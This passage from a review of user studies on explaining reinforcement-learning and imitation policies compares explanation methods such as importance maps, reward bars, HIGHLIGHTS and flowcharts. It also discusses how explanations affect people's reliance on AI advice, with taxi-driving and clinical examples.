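With ten people per group, the recognition scores are very imprecise. Still, a score of 4% is probably worse than guessing on a multiple-choice question, which suggests that ordinary runs misled people about how the policy would behave elsewhere. The same could happen with a policy that imitates a taxi driver, because its ordinary runs mostly pass through streets the driver knew.

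### Recognising a goal

Predicting one action is a narrow test, because many goals can lead to the same next move. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested whether people could work out which goals earned a program the most reward, with 127 participants for a driving simulation and 159 for Pac-Man. The programs had different rewards. For example, one driving program earned most for speed, and another for staying in the right-hand lane. For each program, participants compared pairs of goals and chose the one they thought earned more reward.

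Participants saw moments from the program's behaviour, chosen at random or by a method called HIGHLIGHTS. In the driving task, HIGHLIGHTS chose moments with a large gap in value between the best and worst available actions. VIPER uses the same gap to weight states. Half of the groups saw short videos, and the others saw still pictures with reward bars.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both tasks. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the reward bars had no significant overall benefit. People who saw reward bars were no more satisfied or confident than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, even though they understood the programs better. In *ACTER*, people gave high ratings to explanations that didn't help them.

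The researchers acknowledge that the test suited reward bars unusually well, because the bars directly display the quantities people had to compare. The bars also require a reward with named parts. A GAIL discriminator produces only a single score, which can't be split into bars. The additive reward of Chang and colleagues could be displayed this way, but displaying it clearly would not correct its errors.

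In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four existing explanation methods on a similar task. They trained Ms. Pac-Man programs to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 online participants answered four questions per method. For each question, they saw a game situation with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the program had.

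| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Importance map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

People's success with expected rewards came mostly from one of the four goals. They identified the program whose goal was to lose a life in about half of cases, because it was the only one with negative expected rewards, but they did little better than chance on the other three. The importance maps misled people, since the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People seem to have assumed that the network would look at the same things as a person with that goal.

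People's confidence also did not reliably predict their accuracy. More confident answers were more often correct with the videos, but less often correct with the descriptions of the next action. Accuracy did not correlate with how easy people found the task or how well they thought they understood an explanation for any of the methods.

The best explanation showed the program in action. This suggests comparing any importance map for a taxi policy with a few simulated drives, which are easy to produce. Readers might learn more about where the policy goes by watching it search for ten minutes than from one of xGAIL's maps.

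The choice of scenes matters, however. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 133 online participants videos of three Pac-Man programs, one of which had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The four groups saw scenes chosen either at random or by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar scenes, with or without importance maps. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS scenes were significantly better at naming the objects that mattered to each program, but the maps made no significant difference. There were signs that the maps helped people describe strategies in their own words when the scenes were well chosen, though most participants didn't mention using them.

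### Noticing that something is wrong

Importance maps have been more successful at revealing faults. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), non-experts watched two programs play Breakout. One had learned to rely on extra pixels that gave hints about which move to make. Without importance maps, 67.7% of the participants thought this program mainly used the ball. After watching the same videos with maps, 67.7% said it used the hint pixels, and 58.1% correctly judged that the other program had the more robust strategy.

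Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so part of the improvement may come from a second viewing. An importance map was also especially well suited to revealing this fault, because the hints were separate from everything else on the screen and had no proper role in the game. But imitators can learn faults of this kind, such as braking only when a dashboard light is on.

The program in the war game had a subtler fault. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had learned its estimates during training, when it sometimes attacked at random, and kept them after the random attacks stopped. Only eight of the 124 participants recognised this, and all eight had seen reward bars. This is evidence in favour of the bars, as Anderson and colleagues argue, but about 60 people saw them, so most people with the relevant information still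 missed the fault. People who saw reward bars also reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only importance maps.

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues tested explanations of safety with 270 participants. Their program steered an object past obstacles to a goal while an adversary sometimes forced the program to take bad actions. A protected version could switch to a safer policy when the estimated risk was high. One type of explanation gave the expected reward and risk in single situations, and another drew the whole policy as a graph of grouped states. xSRL combines the two.

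Participants answered questions about what the program would do in a dangerous state, why, and whether it would reach the goal. They also chose the safer of two programs. The last column averages the results for three ways of protecting the program.

| Explanation | Correct about unprotected programs | Correct about protected programs | Chose the safer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single situations | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
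| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, as they had hypothesized. The table supports this only for the protected programs, and even there the advantage over the graph is uncertain. The graph's published scores on the three protected programs average 64.5%, not 73.7%, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. For the unprotected programs, where a reader most needs to notice danger, the combination was no better than the graph alone.

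The study had no group without an explanation. All participants had watched videos in which the program failed under attack and succeeded with protection, so they may have recognised the safer program from the videos. The graphs correctly predicted the program's action in 42.8% of steps for the unprotected program under attack and in only about a third of steps for the protected ones, yet people answered better about the protected programs. They may have learned the general pattern from the graph, but they can't have relied on it for the program's individual actions.

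### Teaching people a strategy

For a person who wants to drive a taxi well, an explanation should be tested by whether it improves their own decisions, not by whether it helps them predict a program. The best evidence that explanations can improve people's decisions comes from policies that weren't learned from human demonstrations.

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) studied policies, discovered by reinforcement learning, for deciding what information to gather before making a choice. Their method searches for a short rule that describes a large share of a policy's behaviour and leaves out cases that would make the rule complicated. They gave people these rules as flowcharts. In large experiments with three kinds of planning problem, people with flowcharts made better decisions than people without them, even though the flowcharts left out part of the policy. In another experiment, the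 flowcharts also worked better than training with performance feedback.

In 2025, Schut and colleagues tried to teach four chess grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from the program and kept those that a weaker version of it could learn from examples. The grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four found more of the program's moves in new positions than they had at the start. However, the study compared each player's score with their own earlier score, so practice with this type of puzzle could explain part of the improvement.

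The weaker program stood in for a reader, as a neural network did in Wehner and colleagues' work, but Schut and colleagues then tested the selected concepts on people.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) borrowed a method from mathematics lessons, in which pupils find and correct mistakes in worked solutions. Participants learned the policies of two simulated robots. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package, balancing the length of the route against a penalty for driving through mud. The display showed the mud as coloured squares, so participants had to learn the penalty from the taxi's routes instead of relying on common sense.

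Everyone watched the same demonstrations and then practised on the same new maps.

1. The control group drew the route that they thought the robot would take.
2. The self-explanation group also explained why.
3. The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained the mistake, and then drew and explained the right one. The wrong routes came from common errors in earlier studies.
4. All groups received feedback if their routes were wrong, and took a test immediately afterwards and another one 24 to 36 hours later.

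Of the 39 people who took the first test, 30 returned for the second. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly on either test in how many routes they got right or in how much reward their routes lost compared with the best ones. The two experimental groups improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse, but those differences weren't significant either ($p$ = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for lost reward). The abstract still presents them as evidence of better retention. Only eight people from one group and ten from another took the second test, and Narayan estimates that a proper study would need 20 to 40 people per group.

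Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers in writing, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, for example by asking whether a detour was worth it. Only two mostly copied what they had seen. The first group also tended to do better on the tests. This suggests that many people do informal inverse reinforcement learning when they watch someone act, although people who reason well may simply write better explanations. Someone who sees a few recorded taxi trips may already have an idea of the driver's preferences before seeing any explanation of a reward network.

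None of these policies came from adversarial imitation, and the findings apply only partly to policies that do. AlphaZero plays better than any person, and the planning policies were better than people's usual strategies. An imitator is trained only to match its demonstrator, so experts have little to learn from it. Using an imitator's policy to teach people makes most sense when the demonstrators are unusually good, like the high-earning drivers in the cGAIL study.

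The other difference is that an imitator always comes with demonstrations, which a beginner could study directly. Training and explaining a network is therefore worth the effort only if the explanation teaches more than the recordings do in the same time. A flowchart might well do this by summarising thousands of trips, provided we judge it by the new driver's earnings rather than the chart's fidelity.

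### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Huber and colleagues also asked people which of two Pac-Man programs they would want to play on their behalf. People who had seen the HIGHLIGHTS scenes chose the better program significantly more often than people who had seen random scenes. The researchers call this appropriate trust. The test measures whether people can pick the better program, but not whether they would overrule its mistakes.

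To measure reliance, researchers have to count correct and incorrect advice separately. Suppose a taxi policy gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Without an explanation, a driver follows 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With an explanation, the driver follows 90% of both. If a decision is good only when the driver follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, good decisions rise from 66 to 74, even though the driver follows more of the wrong advice.

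The explanation seems to help only because the driver has become more obedient, and the driver has lost all ability to tell good advice from bad. In a district where only half of the policy's advice is right, the same explanation lowers the number of good decisions from 60 to 50.

The most relevant experiments have been done with doctors. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors patient cases and asked them to prescribe doses of two drugs. For each case, the doctors saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI's suggestion with a simple display of which patient features had mattered most.

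The AI's suggestions significantly changed the doctors' prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not make the suggestions more influential. How useful doctors said the explanations were also did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. The experiment measured how far the doctors moved towards the advice, not whether they relied on it appropriately. An ideal explanation would make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, and these two effects could cancel out in this measure.

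The setting is close to the one that Chang and colleagues modelled with AIRL. The AI's suggestions significantly changed the prescriptions, but seeing colleagues' doses did not. An imitator's advice is a prediction of what colleagues would do, but because it comes from a program, doctors might give it more weight than they would give the colleagues themselves. A clear statement of where the advice comes from could therefore matter more than a list of important features.

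Jabbour and colleagues included deliberately bad advice in another experiment from 2023, in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute breathing failure. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI, and predictions from a model with a built-in bias lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw importance maps, which often marked irrelevant parts of the X-ray, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly different from the drop without maps. Most clinicians evidently didn't use the evidence in the maps that something was wrong.

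This seems to conflict with the Breakout study, where most people noticed the hint pixels, but the tasks were different. The Breakout participants had to compare two programs and name what each one used, so finding the fault was their whole task, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. An explanation that helps an engineer audit a policy may therefore fail to protect the people who use the policy's advice every day.

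Explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI's advice when they make the advice easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanation let them verify the route quickly. Explanations that took as much effort to check as the maze took to solve did little to reduce over-reliance.

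A reader can see whether a route through a maze is open or blocked. A driver would find it harder to check an explanation like "The policy goes northeast because of the pick-ups around the market", because that requires knowing the current number of pick-ups and whether the policy responds to them. If the explanation mentioned something the driver could see, such as "few taxis are waiting at the market now", the driver could at least reject advice based on outdated information.

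### No direct test for GAIL or AIRL

Searches of arXiv, where most of this research appears, found no study that tested explanations of a GAIL or AIRL network on people who rely on the network. Medical or transport journals may contain one. The taxi researchers didn't check their findings with drivers. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez consulted one clinical expert about their learned reward, and Kohler and colleagues used a computer, not people, to measure readability.

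The closest study is *Explaining by Imitating* (2023), which describes INTERPOLE, a readable imitation model. The model represents a decision-maker's changing beliefs, such as how likely a doctor thinks a disease is, and the boundaries at which those beliefs lead to a different action. Its purpose is similar to that of the AIRL-based models of clinicians, but it isn't adversarial.

Nine clinicians compared ways of presenting decisions. All nine preferred seeing how beliefs changed to seeing only the sequence of actions and observations. Seven preferred decision boundaries to reward functions, but this result is weak, because a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time if clinicians had no general preference. More importantly, the clinicians only rated the presentations and didn't use the explanations to predict anyone's decisions or judge advice. Still, the second result is a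 reason to test AIRL's explanations with readers early, because AIRL's main product is a reward function.

Researchers could adopt designs from the experiments on game-playing programs. They could train several taxi policies with known differences, as Towers and colleagues did with Ms. Pac-Man, and test whether planners can tell them apart. They could also plant a fault, such as an input that reveals the driver's next turn, and count how many engineers find it. The participants would have to be planners and engineers, since students and online workers who spend 14 minutes on a game have little reason to study an explanation closely.

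In Pac-Man, people only have to understand the program, but an imitation policy is trained to copy a driver, so the design would need a new way of scoring. Researchers should score each prediction twice, against the policy's choice and against the driver's withheld choice in the same situation. An explanation that raised the first score and lowered the second would be misleading people about the driver.
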